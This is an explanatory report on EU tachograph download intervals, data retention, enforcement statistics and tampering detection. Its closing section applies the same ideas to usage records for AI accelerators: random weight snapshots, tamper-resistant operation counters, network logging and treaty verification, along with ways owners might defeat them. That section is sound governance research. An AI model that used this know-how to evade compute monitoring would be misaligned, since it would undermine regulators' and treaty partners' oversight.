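A vehicle unit stops normal operation 15 years after its security certificates take effect, which may happen before a workshop installs the unit. For the next three months, it can only be used for downloading. That is about as long as the 90-day interval between downloads, so an operator that has kept to its schedule has roughly one more interval to collect the final records.

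### How many downloads can an operator miss?

A simple inequality connects memory and download intervals. Suppose an operator downloads the data on day 0 and must do so again every D days. The oldest uncopied record then dates from just after the day 0 download. If the operator misses the next k downloads, the following one is due on day (k + 1) × D.

That download may also be late by G days, perhaps because the truck is abroad or the card reader is broken. By then, the oldest uncopied record is (k + 1) × D + G days old. The device must still have it, so its capacity of C days has to satisfy this condition:

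C ≥ (k + 1) × D + G

The vehicle unit's memory holds 365 days of data (C), and the data must be downloaded every 90 days (D). If three downloads in a row are missed, the next is due 360 days after the last successful one (4 × 90), which leaves five days for a delay. Missing a fourth would require 450 days of memory. The table covers the legal intervals and two shorter ones, with capacities based on the average activity that the specification assumes.

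| Device and interval | C | D | Downloads it can miss | Days left for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle unit, EU limit | 365 | 90 | 3 | 5 |
| Vehicle unit, UK limit before April 2015 | 365 | 56 | 5 | 29 |
| Older driver card, EU limit | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2 driver card, EU limit | 56 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Older driver card, weekly | 28 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Older driver card, daily | 28 | 1 | 27 | 0 |

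The older card has no margin under the EU limit. If the operator downloads it one day late, an average driver who uses it every day loses a day of records. With version 2 of the card, the operator can miss one download without losing records, provided that the next one is exactly on time.

This is the wrong way round, given what an operator can recover. If a vehicle unit loses data, the downloads from the driver cards should contain most of the same activities. Data lost from a driver card is harder to recover, because the vehicle units have no copy of the manual entries and some of the missing work may be recorded in another company's trucks.

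The UK's 2015 change lengthened the interval between vehicle unit downloads, which reduced the number an operator could miss without losing data from five to three. The unit still has far more margin than either card, so the longer interval saved work with a fairly small loss of safety. Downloading a card more often adds work but increases its margin. A weekly download gives an older card the same tolerance for missed downloads as the vehicle unit, without any change to the hardware.

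An operator can also turn the inequality around to choose an interval:

D ≤ (C − G) ÷ (k + 1)

If a driver's card begins to overwrite on day 25, its real capacity is 24 days. To allow for one missed download and a two-day delay, the operator should download the card every (24 − 2) ÷ 2 = 11 days. Using the 28 days in the specification would give an interval of 13 days, which is too long for this driver because the oldest records would need to last 28 days after one missed download and the same delay.

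The calculation assumes that the operator knows when a download has failed, but it may not know if the wrong company lock is in place. An operator could download a truck's data on days 90, 180, 270 and 360, see no error each time and still have none of its drivers' records. With average use, the vehicle unit would start to overwrite those records about a week after the fourth download. Someone therefore has to open the files and check that they contain the expected days and drivers.

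## How far back can inspectors look?

Roadside officers can ask a driver to account for the current day and the previous 56 days, while inspectors at the operator's premises can ask for at least the last 12 months of downloaded data. The roadside period was 28 days until 31 December 2024. When it doubled, some drivers' cards had too little memory to cover it, so the missing records now have to come from the operator's archive during roadside checks.

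The split between a short record for the driver and a long one for the vehicle goes back to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2135/98* (1998), which introduced the digital tachograph. Its preamble called for a record of the driver's last few days and of the vehicle's last several months.

### What the driver must show

The current rule is in Article 36 of the European Union's Regulation 165/2014, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2020/1054. A driver in a vehicle with a digital tachograph must be able to produce the driver card, any manual records and printouts from the current day and the preceding 56 days, and the paper sheets from any vehicle with an analogue tachograph driven in the same period. The article doesn't state how many days the card itself must cover.

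The UK government's guidance, *Tachograph rules*, still gives a 28-day window for domestic journeys and for those under the AETR, a treaty that applies similar rules in countries outside the EU. It gives 56 days for journeys to or from an EU member state.

The longer window also covers earlier domestic work. According to RHA's *New 56 day tacho rules*, a guide from a UK hauliers' association, a driver travelling into Europe needs the paper charts from any older vehicles driven in the past 56 days. But the UK guidance also tells drivers to return used charts to the operator within 42 days, so a driver who used an old truck at home seven weeks ago may have to get that chart back before crossing the Channel.

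The window limits what the driver must produce, but an officer with a control card can also read the vehicle unit, which may hold a year of records for that truck. Article 36(3) allows officers to analyse data from the tachograph and sets no limit in days. Whether they can penalise an offence from eight months ago depends partly on national law.

### Why 28 days became 56

In its text of the 2020 amendment, the Council of the EU (2020) justified the window by saying that effective enforcement requires roadside officers to be able to check driving and rest times for the current day and the preceding 56 days. This explains why the window should be long, but not why it should be 56 days rather than 42 or 70.

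The most likely explanation is that the same amendment introduced rest rules that run over several weeks. Weekly rests normally last at least 45 hours, but drivers can reduce some to 24. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Driving & rest times*, a driver in international goods transport may now take two reduced weekly rests in a row outside the employer's member state. But the driver must take at least four weekly rests in any four consecutive weeks, two of them full-length.

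An officer needs four complete weeks of records to check that condition in full. The regulation counts weeks from Monday to Sunday, so the old window contained four complete weeks if the officer stopped the driver on a Monday, but only three on any other day. The new window always contains at least seven. The Council of the EU expected officers to check this exception from tachograph records on the road and at operators' premises, since the records show where each rest began and ended.

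Another new rule allows a driver, in exceptional circumstances, to exceed the daily and weekly driving limits by up to two hours to get home for a weekly rest. The driver must make up the extra time with an equal period of rest by the end of the third following week.

If a driver uses this exception on a Saturday, the deadline for the extra rest is a Sunday 22 days later, so an officer cannot establish a breach before the following Monday. Under the earlier 28-day window, officers then had six days to catch the breach at the roadside before that Saturday's record passed out of view, compared with 34 days under the 56-day window.

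The new rest rules have applied since 20 August 2020, but the longer window took effect more than four years later. Until then, officers had to enforce rules that applied across four-week periods with a window barely long enough.

Even now, some checks are not meant to be done at the roadside. Operators must organise work so that drivers can return home, or to the operator's base, every three or four weeks. The operator keeps the evidence, which may include duty rosters and travel tickets, at its premises. According to the European Commission, officers should not expect the driver to carry it. They can instead ask the authorities in the operator's member state for more information.

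### When the window outgrew the card

The 2020 amendment also required tachographs and cards to have enough memory for all the data that Regulation 165/2014 requires. Since August 2023, new driver cards have been able to hold data for 56 average days, but a card is valid for up to five years, so many drivers still had older ones when the inspection window doubled.

Member states could have recalled the older cards. Article 26(7a), also added in 2020, allows but does not oblige the issuing authority to require a driver to replace a card if this is necessary to comply with the technical specifications. When smart tachographs were introduced, the European Commission also decided against asking drivers to exchange valid first-generation cards. Replacing cards early costs money and takes time, and the problem disappears as the old cards expire.

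The European Commission's public page on tachographs can give the impression that the problem doesn't exist, because it describes the driver card as storing at least 56 days of activity and does not mention older cards. Trade bodies were more careful. RHA told its readers that cards for version 2 of the smart tachograph would have no trouble, but that version 1 cards might have capacity limits. The Spanish hauliers' federation Fenadismer advised members to check that their cards could hold the full period, according to El Periódico del Azulejo's *La nueva medida que aplica a los transportistas*.

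Countries may also have started enforcement at different times. The Spanish newspaper reported that there would be no penalties until 1 March, about two months after the change. RHA had seen no sign of a grace period and expected rigid enforcement.

In a set of questions and answers in 2026, the European Commission accepted that some older cards may not have room for the full period, according to trans.iNFO's *EU clarifies tachograph checks*. Drivers with such cards can carry printouts for the missing days or show files that the operator has sent them. *EU clarifies border-crossing records*, also from trans.iNFO, adds that a gap caused by an older card's technical limits is not automatically an infringement if other records cover it.

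This guidance explains how to apply the existing rules and does not change them. The Commission's page on driving and rest times has a disclaimer that its answers do not commit the Commission, and the tachograph answers presumably have the same status. They are consistent with Article 36, which sets no number of days for the card itself. If an officer insisted on seeing all 56 days on an older card, the card might not be able to provide them.

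An operator may have to send a driver the last two files downloaded from the driver's card to cover the 57 days an officer can ask for. Suppose the driver uses an older card every day, the card holds exactly 28 days, and the operator downloads it every 28 days. If an officer stops the driver ten days after the last download, the card covers the last 28 days, including the current one, and the latest file extends that to 38. The file before that covers the rest. Under these assumptions, the latest file is never enough on its own, whenever the stop happens. Many drivers would need less because days off take up less memory.

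If the operator sends the original file, the officer can check its digital signature with suitable software. A printout has no digital signature, so the officer may have to compare it with other records, such as those in the vehicle unit. But a driver can show a printout without a phone signal or anyone at the depot to answer a call at night. An operator with older cards in its fleet could send each driver the latest files immediately after every download, so that the driver has them when an officer asks.

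The guidance also makes the operator's download schedule more important to the driver. If the operator misses a download and an older card overwrites the data, no file or card printout can replace it.

Drivers with new cards can also have gaps in their records. A replacement for a lost card starts empty, and any data that hadn't been downloaded from the lost card is gone. The driver may continue without a card for up to 15 days, or longer if the vehicle needs more time to return to base. During that time, the driver must make a printout at the start and end of each journey and add any work or rest that the tachograph didn't record. For the next eight weeks, these printouts and the operator's earlier downloads have to fill the gaps in the new card's record.

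Cards from outside the EU also cause gaps. According to trans.iNFO, a card from a non-EU country in the AETR may lack some functions of the newest EU cards, and the driver must then meet the record-keeping rules another way.

### Twelve months at the operator's premises

Article 10(5) of EU Regulation 561/2006 requires operators to keep all data downloaded from vehicle units and driver cards for at least 12 months after recording. Inspectors must be able to access the data from the operator's premises, directly or remotely, so an operator can store its files with an outside service. Article 33(2) of Regulation 165/2014 also requires operators to produce the data or hand them over when an authorised officer asks.

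The 12 months run from the date of each record, not the date of the download. Suppose an operator downloads a truck's data on 30 June, and the file goes back to 2 April. The operator must keep the June records until the end of the following June. If it deletes only whole files, the April records will be almost 15 months old by then.

It could delete the older days from a vehicle unit file sooner, because each day has its own signature. Deleting days from a driver card's activity file, however, would invalidate the single signature that covers the remaining days.

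Related records have different retention periods. The European Commission lists one year for duty rosters and at least two years for the working-time records required by Directive 2002/15/EC, which limits the total hours mobile workers in road transport spend on driving, loading, paperwork and other work. Regulation 165/2014 sets the periods for paper sheets, workshop reports and the authorities' registers.

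| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded tachograph data | Operator | 12 months after recording |
| Record sheets and required printouts | Operator | 1 year after use |
| Duty rosters | Operator | 1 year after the period covered |
| Working-time records | Employer | 2 years |
| Workshop reports on irregularities put right | Workshop or authority | 2 years after the report |
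| Details of issued, lost, stolen or defective driver cards | Issuing authority | At least the card's period of validity |

The first two rows match, so an operator with both old and new trucks can use one rule for paper and digital records. The two-year periods are harder to reconcile with the rest. Suppose an inspector finds an 18-month-old workshop report about a tachograph that was recording incorrectly. The inspector would want to know what the truck was doing in the weeks before the repair, but the operator may already have lawfully deleted the files from those weeks. The working-time records should still exist, but they may be based on the same faulty data.

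Directive 2002/15/EC limits average working time to 48 hours a week, normally over four months, so an inspector has to add up many weeks of records to find a single breach. This is a practical reason for the longer period. Two years of records cover six complete four-month periods, compared with three in a 12-month archive, which makes it easier to tell one busy season from a regular practice.

### Comparing the archive with the vehicle unit

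Operators must keep records for 12 months, which is almost the same length as the vehicle unit's minimum memory of 365 average days. An inspector can therefore look in the truck for a second copy of the records from most of that period.

The second copy is most useful for finding missing files. A digital signature shows whether somebody has altered a file, but not whether the operator has withheld one. If the vehicle unit shows nine hours of driving on 14 March and the archive has no record for that truck that day, the archive is incomplete. Regulation 165/2014 encourages this kind of check by calling for officers to examine, where appropriate, any tachographs and driver cards on site when they visit an operator.

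A match between the two copies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both come from the same recording. If a driver selected rest while loading pallets, the archive and the vehicle unit will both show rest, and an inspector will need outside evidence, such as a time-stamped delivery note, to detect the false entry.

The copies also cover slightly different periods. Just before a 90-day download is due, the newest three months of data exist only in the vehicle unit, while the older nine months or so should be in both the unit and the archive. An inspector who checks only the archive could miss the most recent offences. But the trucks may be on the road when the inspector arrives, so a full comparison can require several visits or the operator's help.

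Heavy use reduces how far back inspectors can compare an operator's records with the vehicle unit's. If three busy drivers keep a truck running around the clock, its unit may start to overwrite its oldest records after about 222 days. The operator would still have to keep its own copy for the full year, but inspectors would have nothing in the truck to compare with the oldest 143 days of that copy.

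The sale of a truck separates the two copies. The seller must keep its files until they are 12 months old, but the vehicle unit leaves with the truck. Company locks prevent the buyer from reading the seller's data, but they don't stop an inspector with a control card. The inspector first has to find the truck, which may be in another country. If the new owner uses the truck heavily, the seller's records may be overwritten within months. Member states must help each other with enforcement, but a request to read one used truck's data abroad may be hard to justify unless the suspicion is serious.

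Replacing the vehicle unit has a similar effect, since the new unit starts with none of the truck's history. The old unit can keep its memory for up to 12 months without power, but somebody has to keep it and know which truck it came from. The recent replacement deadlines caused this problem across much of the international fleet at once. If a workshop fitted a truck's new unit on 18 August 2025, the unit would not hold a full year of records until August 2026. Vans that received their first tachograph on 1 July 2026 will not have a full year of records until July 2027.

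Records go back further when a vehicle is lightly used. With a single driver, a vehicle unit may keep about 1,000 days of activity, so an inspector could find records in the truck that the operator lawfully deleted from its archive more than a year earlier.

### Can an operator keep the data for longer?

The 12 months are a minimum, and neither transport regulation sets a maximum. The upper limit comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which allows an organisation to keep data about identifiable people only for as long as it needs it for a stated purpose. Tachograph files fall under this rule because they show where named drivers were and when they worked or rested.

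For the first 12 months, the law requires the operator to keep the files, so a driver has no right to have them deleted. From month 13, the operator needs another reason to keep them.

Article 7 of Regulation 165/2014 requires member states to ensure that personal data is processed under the regulation only to check compliance with a list of transport laws, and it expressly mentions operators' records. The list includes Directive 2002/15/EC, so an operator that uses tachograph files as part of its working-time records has a good argument for keeping them for two years. Keeping five years of driver data to compare how quickly staff make deliveries would be much harder to justify.

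Even the two-year argument may not apply to every part of a file. Working-time records must show hours, but not normally the truck's position after every three hours of driving. The driver card signs its activity file separately from the files that hold positions, so an operator could in principle delete the positions after 12 months and keep the hours with their signature intact. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which organisations should hold no more personal data than they need, also supports deleting the positions.

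Legal disputes are another reason to keep data. If a driver claims unpaid overtime or the authorities are investigating a crash, the operator can keep the relevant files until the case ends. This justifies keeping certain files for certain drivers, but it would be hard to justify keeping everyone's data this way in case a dispute arises.

The vehicle unit deletes records only to make room for new ones, so a lightly used truck may still hold personal data about drivers who left the company more than two years ago. The operator can delete its own copies on schedule, but it cannot clear the truck's memory, because the rules against destroying evidence also prevent it from erasing old personal data.

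## Do the download and retention duties work in practice?

Inspectors use operators' archives, and a missing file usually leaves a trace in some other record. But no EU statistic shows how often operators miss a download, because the official figures group missed downloads with other problems with records. The scheme is also weaker against false data than against missing data, since a tachograph signs false and true readings in the same way.

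An inspector can end up without accurate data in three ways. The operator may never have downloaded the data, in which case the device may have overwritten the only copy. The operator may have downloaded the data but deleted or withheld the file. Or the file may be complete and validly signed but contain false data because somebody interfered with the motion sensor.

### How missing data shows

The quickest check is to read the date of the last download, which the vehicle unit and the driver card both store. If an officer reads a card on 20 May and the last download was on 1 April, the operator is three weeks late, assuming the driver has worked for it throughout. But each device keeps only one download date, so an operator can erase this evidence by downloading the card the evening before an inspection.

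Each file downloaded from a vehicle unit includes the time of that download and the date of the previous company download. If a file from 1 July gives 2 April as the previous download, the operator should also have a file from 2 April. An operator that doesn't have that file has probably lost it or is withholding it.

The daily counter on the driver card shows how many recorded days are missing between two files, but not what the driver did on those days. Odometer readings can help, because under the European Commission's specification the card stores the reading at the start and end of each period in which the driver uses a vehicle.

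Suppose the archive shows that a driver removed a card from a truck at 212,400 kilometres and that the next card was inserted at 212,750. Somebody drove the 350 kilometres in between, either without a card or with one whose records are missing from the archive. The vehicle unit should show which, because it stores driving without a card as an event. Driving without a card may have been lawful, since a driver who has lost a card can drive without one for a time.

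The driver card also stores events that point to a break in the record, such as a session that did not close correctly. Another is a "time overlap", where the card appears to have been inserted in a second vehicle before it was removed from the first. A clock error could also cause an overlap, so an overlap justifies further checks but does not prove fraud.

These comparisons work best when different people hold the devices. If an operator deletes a card file to hide an illegally long day, the truck's vehicle unit still has a record of the driving. The driver's card may have one too, and the driver may have asked for a copy of the file. A self-employed driver with one truck holds the card, the vehicle unit and the archive, so comparing them offers much less protection.

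It is also weaker for drivers who work for several companies, because an inspector may have to find another company's truck to learn what happened on a missing day.

### How much do inspectors check?

Directive 2006/22/EC, the EU's enforcement directive, requires each member state to check at least 3% of the days that drivers work. At least 30% of the days checked must come from roadside checks, and at least 50% from visits to operators' premises.

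The most recent EU-wide results appear to be those for 2021 and 2022, published in the European Commission's *Implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024) and its accompanying staff paper, *Social rules in road transport* (2024). Both rely on reports from national authorities. The number of days per driver in the table below comes from dividing the totals.

| Checks in 2021 and 2022 | Roadside | Premises |
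|---|---|---|
| Working days checked | 72.4 million | 39.3 million |
| Drivers checked | 3.75 million | 0.58 million |
| Working days checked per driver | 19 | 68 |
| Offences found | 1.53 million | 1.50 million |
| Offences per 100 working days | 2.11 | 3.81 |
| Share of offences concerning driving time records | 19% | 35% |
| Share of offences concerning the recording equipment | 11% | 13% |

The number of days checked per driver is good evidence that the archives are useful. An average check at the premises covered 68 working days per driver, or more than three months at five days a week. The smallest driver cards in use at the time held about 28 working days of records, so inspectors probably relied heavily on downloaded files.

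The European Commission reports that member states checked 4.7% of working days on average, above the 3% minimum. Six countries fell short, including Malta at 0.5% and Ireland at 0.7%. The 4.7% figure matches the unweighted average of the 27 national percentages, which gives Malta the same weight as Germany. Without Romania, which reported 21.3%, that average would be 4.1%.

The same method obscures a larger shortfall in checks at operators' premises. The Commission reports that these checks covered 47% of the days checked, close to the required 50%, and this figure also matches a simple average of the national figures. The EU totals give a share of only 35% (39.3 million of 111.7 million days). Eight member states met the required split. The shortfall matters for the download duty because inspectors normally test the archive at the operator's premises.

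Premises checks also found more offences per day examined than roadside checks, so the Commission called them more efficient. Part of the difference arises because inspectors at the premises can look for missing archives. Without the offences concerning driving time records, premises checks would still have found more, at about 2.5 offences per 100 working days compared with 1.7 at the roadside. Inspectors may also choose to visit operators they already suspect.

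Enforcement capacity, by contrast, has fallen. The number of officers trained to analyse digital tachograph records fell from 20,058 in 2019–2020 to 17,081 in 2021–2022, and the number of devices for reading the data fell by more than a third, to 8,336. Incomplete reporting may explain some of the decline, since Romania checked the largest share of working days but reported no devices. The European Union (2024) has since specified training in analysing tachograph data and detecting manipulation.

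### Why nobody knows how many downloads operators miss

National authorities reported about 3.03 million offences for 2021 and 2022. The largest category, at some 27% or roughly 820,000, was offences concerning driving time records. Inspectors found about 525,000 of these record offences at operators' premises.

None of the published figures counts missed downloads separately. The category covers missing driving time records in general, so it could include an operator that never downloaded a card, one that deleted its files and one that lost its paper sheets.

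Differences between countries also make the figures a poor measure of compliance. Offences involving records made up 74% of the offences found at premises in Poland and 55% in Italy, according to the European Commission. Counting all types of offence, inspectors found 0.08 per 100 working days in Latvia and 12.4 in Cyprus, a roughly 150-fold difference that is unlikely to reflect operators' compliance alone. The Commission's staff paper concludes that member states need to align their enforcement practices.

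The overall offence rate rose from 2.1 per 100 working days in 2019–2020 to 2.7 in 2021–2022. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) nevertheless conclude that enforcement and compliance improved. Both could be true if inspectors became better at choosing which operators to check, but the offence counts alone cannot show whether they did.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026), member states will use a new form to report "lack of records kept by undertaking" as a separate offence, starting with the years 2027 and 2028. This should separate operators' failures to keep records from drivers' failures to make them, but it will not distinguish a missed download from a deleted file.

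The form also covers the number of checks that found no offence and the results of premises checks by fleet size. These figures would show how often checks find no offence and whether small operators have more trouble complying than large ones. If the current reporting deadline still applies, the first national reports will be due by 30 September 2029.

### Liability and penalties

Besides downloading and keeping the data, the operator is required by Article 33 of Regulation 165/2014 to train its drivers, check regularly that they use the tachograph correctly, and avoid incentives that could encourage misuse.

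An operator is liable when its drivers break the tachograph rules, even if the drivers are not its employees. However, EU law lets member states limit this liability to operators that have failed in their own duties, such as training drivers and organising their work properly. Where a member state does so, operators have good reason to keep evidence of their training and checks.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/403* (2016) grades infringements as serious, very serious or most serious. An operator that commits infringements at these levels can lose the "good repute" it needs to keep its licence. Member states must also give operators a risk rating based on the number and gravity of their infringements, and use it to decide which operators to check.

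| Infringement | Grade |
|---|---|
| Falsifying, concealing, suppressing or destroying data | Most serious |
| Having a device in the vehicle that can alter the tachograph's records | Most serious |
| Not keeping record sheets, printouts and downloaded data | Very serious |
| Recorded data not available for at least a year | Very serious |
| Using a driver card for longer than intended, with loss of data | Very serious |
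| Downloading late without losing data | Not listed |

A late download is therefore not a graded infringement in itself, although national law may still punish it. If the delay causes a driver card to overwrite data, the entry about using a card for too long may apply. But that entry concerns the driver's duty, so an inspector might prefer to cite the operator's failure to keep the data.

These grades discourage operators from losing files to hide most driving offences. Driving for 100 to 105 hours in two weeks, against a limit of 90, is a serious infringement, and failing to keep the files risks a higher grade. But driving for 112.5 hours or more is a most serious infringement. An operator that claims to have lost those files by accident may face only the lower grade for failing to keep them, unless an inspector can show that it destroyed or concealed them.

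Each member state sets its own fines. Denmark fines operators from DKK 1,000 for minor infringements to DKK 12,000 (about €1,600) for the most serious, and drivers half as much. Fines in the Netherlands range from €100 to €10,375, depending on severity. Estonia can impose up to €400 for damaging a tachograph or failing to use the required one. The European Commission describes these as general scales and gives no separate fine for a missed download.

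Lithuania increased its penalties for misuse of tachographs and breaches of the driving and rest rules two- to fivefold in 2022. Bulgarian authorities told the Commission that higher penalties had reduced offences, but the staff paper gives no figures to support this. The risk of losing its licence probably deters a large operator more than any of these fines.

### When the signed data is false

A valid signature proves which device produced a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the archive is complete or that the tachograph received accurate readings. If somebody interferes with the motion sensor's signal, the vehicle unit can record rest while the truck is moving. The driver card will store the same false entry, so comparing the two copies will not reveal it.

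There seems to be no official estimate of how common this is, and the published figures cover only what inspectors detect. In 2021 and 2022, misuse or manipulation made up 6% of the offences found at the roadside. That is about 92,000 offences among 3.56 million vehicles stopped, or 2.6 per 100.

That rate cannot be applied to the whole fleet. The category includes misuse of a normal tachograph as well as manipulation. Inspectors do not choose vehicles at random, and they may miss well-hidden devices. National percentages can be even less reliable. Misuse and manipulation accounted for 39% of roadside offences in Malta, but Malta reported stopping only 22 vehicles.

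Checks at operators' premises found 26,926 offences involving the recording equipment, including faulty tachographs, in 2019–2020 and 192,810 in 2021–2022. This sevenfold rise more likely reflects changes in how countries checked or counted than a sudden increase in tampering.

Drivers can also select the wrong activity while parked. Some national authorities told the European Commission that drivers often record unloading as rest instead of "other work", which a better sensor would not prevent.

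Seals are the oldest defence against physical tampering. Approved workshops may break a seal to repair or recalibrate the tachograph, and trained officers may do so for an inspection. Anyone else may break a seal only for a vehicle repair that affects the seal, and the vehicle must then carry a written statement of the time and reason. An approved workshop normally has to replace the seal within seven days. A broken seal without a written statement is therefore a reason for suspicion, even if the officer finds no tampering device.

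At the two-yearly inspection, the workshop checks the seals, looks for manipulation devices or traces of them, and checks the tyre size, which affects the measured distance. The operator knows roughly when the inspection is due, so it could remove a device beforehand. The law also bans having such a device in the vehicle, even unused, and requires member states to prohibit the manufacture, advertising and sale of these devices.

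Smart tachographs check the motion sensor against satellite positions. If the sensor indicates that the truck is stationary while the positions show it moving, the vehicle unit can record a "vehicle motion conflict". Anyone who wants to hide a journey therefore has to falsify both signals consistently. The European Union requires the tachograph to delete positions needed only for this comparison, so the check does not create a permanent record of the whole route.

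The positions the tachograph does keep allow a simpler check. If a truck finished its day 400 kilometres in a straight line from where it started, but its odometer shows only 150 kilometres for the day, the distance record must be wrong unless the truck travelled by ferry or train.

Officers can use the short-range radio link to choose which trucks to stop. This remote early detection also covers motion conflicts, attempts to breach security and the dates of the last two calibrations. Member states had to supply officers with suitable equipment only from August 2024, and only "to an appropriate extent". The link does not transmit the date of the last download, so it cannot help officers find operators that are late with their downloads.

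The published statistics show almost nothing about how well the newer measures work, because only about 2% of the vehicles stopped in 2021 and 2022 had a smart tachograph. The replacement deadlines of 2024 and 2025 have since put the new equipment in many more international trucks, so figures for later years should be more informative.

### What compliance costs

Public estimates of the cost of downloading are hard to find. The operators complained about installation and lost working time with van tachographs, not about downloads. Storage costs very little because the files are small. Most of the cost is labour, equipment and software.

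Most of the labour goes into downloading driver cards. A fleet with 50 trucks and 50 drivers needs about 652 card downloads a year and 203 vehicle unit downloads. If each takes ten minutes by hand, they take about 142 hours in total, or between three and four weeks of full-time work for one employee. Remote downloads would save much of that time, but the operator has to pay for the equipment and the data connection.

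An owner-driver with one truck needs about 17 downloads a year, which would take less than three hours at the same rate. But the driver still needs a company card, a card reader and suitable software, and can't spread the cost over a fleet. This is a stronger argument for cheap, simple tools than for fewer downloads.

Some authorities share the concern about paperwork. According to the European Commission, Finland proposed exempting self-employed drivers from the separate working-time directive because it considered Regulation 561/2006 sufficient for them. The proposal would have left the download duty in place.

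The authorities answer complaints about cost mainly by arguing that the rules protect drivers and honest competitors. An operator that skips downloads saves money and can hide illegal hours, which lets it undercut those that comply. Italian authorities told the European Commission that the European rules had helped protect drivers' health and safety and make competition fairer. They also reported that some operators had adopted better systems for downloading, storing and checking tachograph data. They gave no estimate of the savings or the costs.

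Operators would have to do some of the work even without a download duty, because they can hardly check how their drivers use the tachograph without looking at the data.

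## How much usage data would an AI accelerator produce, and where could it be kept?

An accelerator that stored one 64-byte record a minute would produce 33.6 MB a year, so a gigabyte of flash memory could hold its log for longer than the chip is likely to stay in service. Copies of an AI model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or of the traffic between chips are many thousands of times larger and would have to leave the accelerator almost at once. A periodic download duty makes most sense for records of intermediate size, such as a log of every program the accelerator runs.

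### Why governments might want the records

Some AI rules depend on how much computation a developer uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

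An outsider can estimate a data centre's size and power use, but can learn little from these about what the chips are computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for tamper-resistant monitoring hardware (FlexHEG), gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing power to run finished models and 20% to train new ones, when the whole site is actually working on one large training run. The same chips can do both jobs, so an inspector would need records of the work they did.

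Exporting countries have a similar interest. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a US bill, the Chip Security Act, that would let the Secretary of Commerce monitor how buyers use chips after export.

Treaty partners would want usage records because they could not rely on each other's word. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which five include reporting of computer use and four include monitoring both on the chip and outside it. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the parties would accept continuous on-site verification of total chip usage. If the verification methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the hardware off, so a gap in the records could lead to a very expensive shutdown.

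### Shavit's design from 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early design for AI chip usage records. The accelerator's firmware, the software built into the device, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory to storage that the owner controls. The timing would be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each copy.

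The firmware would also calculate a digest of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. It would store the digest in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. If it used a server, the chip would have to wait for the server to acknowledge the digest before resuming work.

An inspector could later read the digest and ask for the matching weights and a record of the training that produced them. The owner could not substitute the weights of a harmless model, because their digest would differ. The two sides would then check whether the claimed training data and settings produce those weights.

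These snapshots can be rare. Shavit uses a rate of 0.1 a day, or one every ten days on average. At that rate, the chance that an accelerator takes at least one snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or about 95%. A large training run uses many accelerators, and an inspector needs to find a snapshot on only one of them. For an owner with 100,000 accelerators, inspecting about 770 a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days.

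The design has some unsolved problems. The firmware would have to find the weights in the chip's memory, even though different programs store them in different places. It would also have to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit accepts that some accelerators would need an exemption until someone solves this.

### What newer proposals would record

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe "secure meters" that would count arithmetic operations, instructions, memory transfers and data sent off the chip. The user could reset them only under agreed conditions, such as when a licence is renewed. A simpler record would show only how long each accelerator was in use.

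Operation counts get harder to interpret when accelerators work together. Suppose one performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each device adds the total it receives to its own, the first will record 5,000 operations, although the two performed only 3,000 between them.

The design in the FlexHEG study avoids this by keeping a separate count for each accelerator. Every device attaches its table of counts to the data it sends, and the receiver keeps the higher count for each accelerator. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a table for a million accelerators needs roughly 30 MB. New counts replace old ones, so the table doesn't grow with time unless someone keeps earlier versions.

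A more detailed option is to log every kernel (a small program that an accelerator runs), which would help an auditor work out what the computation was for. The study estimates that each accelerator would run ten kernels a second and log about 1 KB for each, or 10 KB/s in total.

Other proposals would collect evidence outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests devices on network cables that log a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. Sensors could also measure the chips' power draw.

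*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taking digests of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector would keep the digests and later challenge the owner to produce some of the original data for checking in a secure facility.

Researchers disagree about how much detail inspectors need. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects totals to be too coarse to detect secret AI development. For instance, an operation count cannot show whether a company is using an approved model for a banned purpose. Cankaya therefore calls for evidence that can identify each piece of work.

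That standard is meant for rival states with the best hackers in the world. A national regulator that only needs to apply a threshold could do much more with totals. Coarse measurements can also reveal the type of work. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

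### Which parts already exist?

Some of the data already exists, but most of the protection that would let an inspector trust it does not.

| Record | Available now | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use | Cloud providers' billing records | Combined records that also cover privately run sites |
| Operations | Counters on chips such as Nvidia's H100 | Counters that the user cannot reset |
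| Power | Electricity meters for whole sites | Sensors for each chip that both sides trust |
| Traffic | Commercial network monitoring equipment | A complete system for treaty inspections |
| Weight digests | Standard methods for calculating digests | Firmware that takes random snapshots |

According to Ansari, the H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator, already counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic. But chipmakers provide such counters for finding faults and improving performance, and users can control and reset them, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. An operator could use them today to keep a log for its own purposes, but an inspector would have little reason to rely on it.

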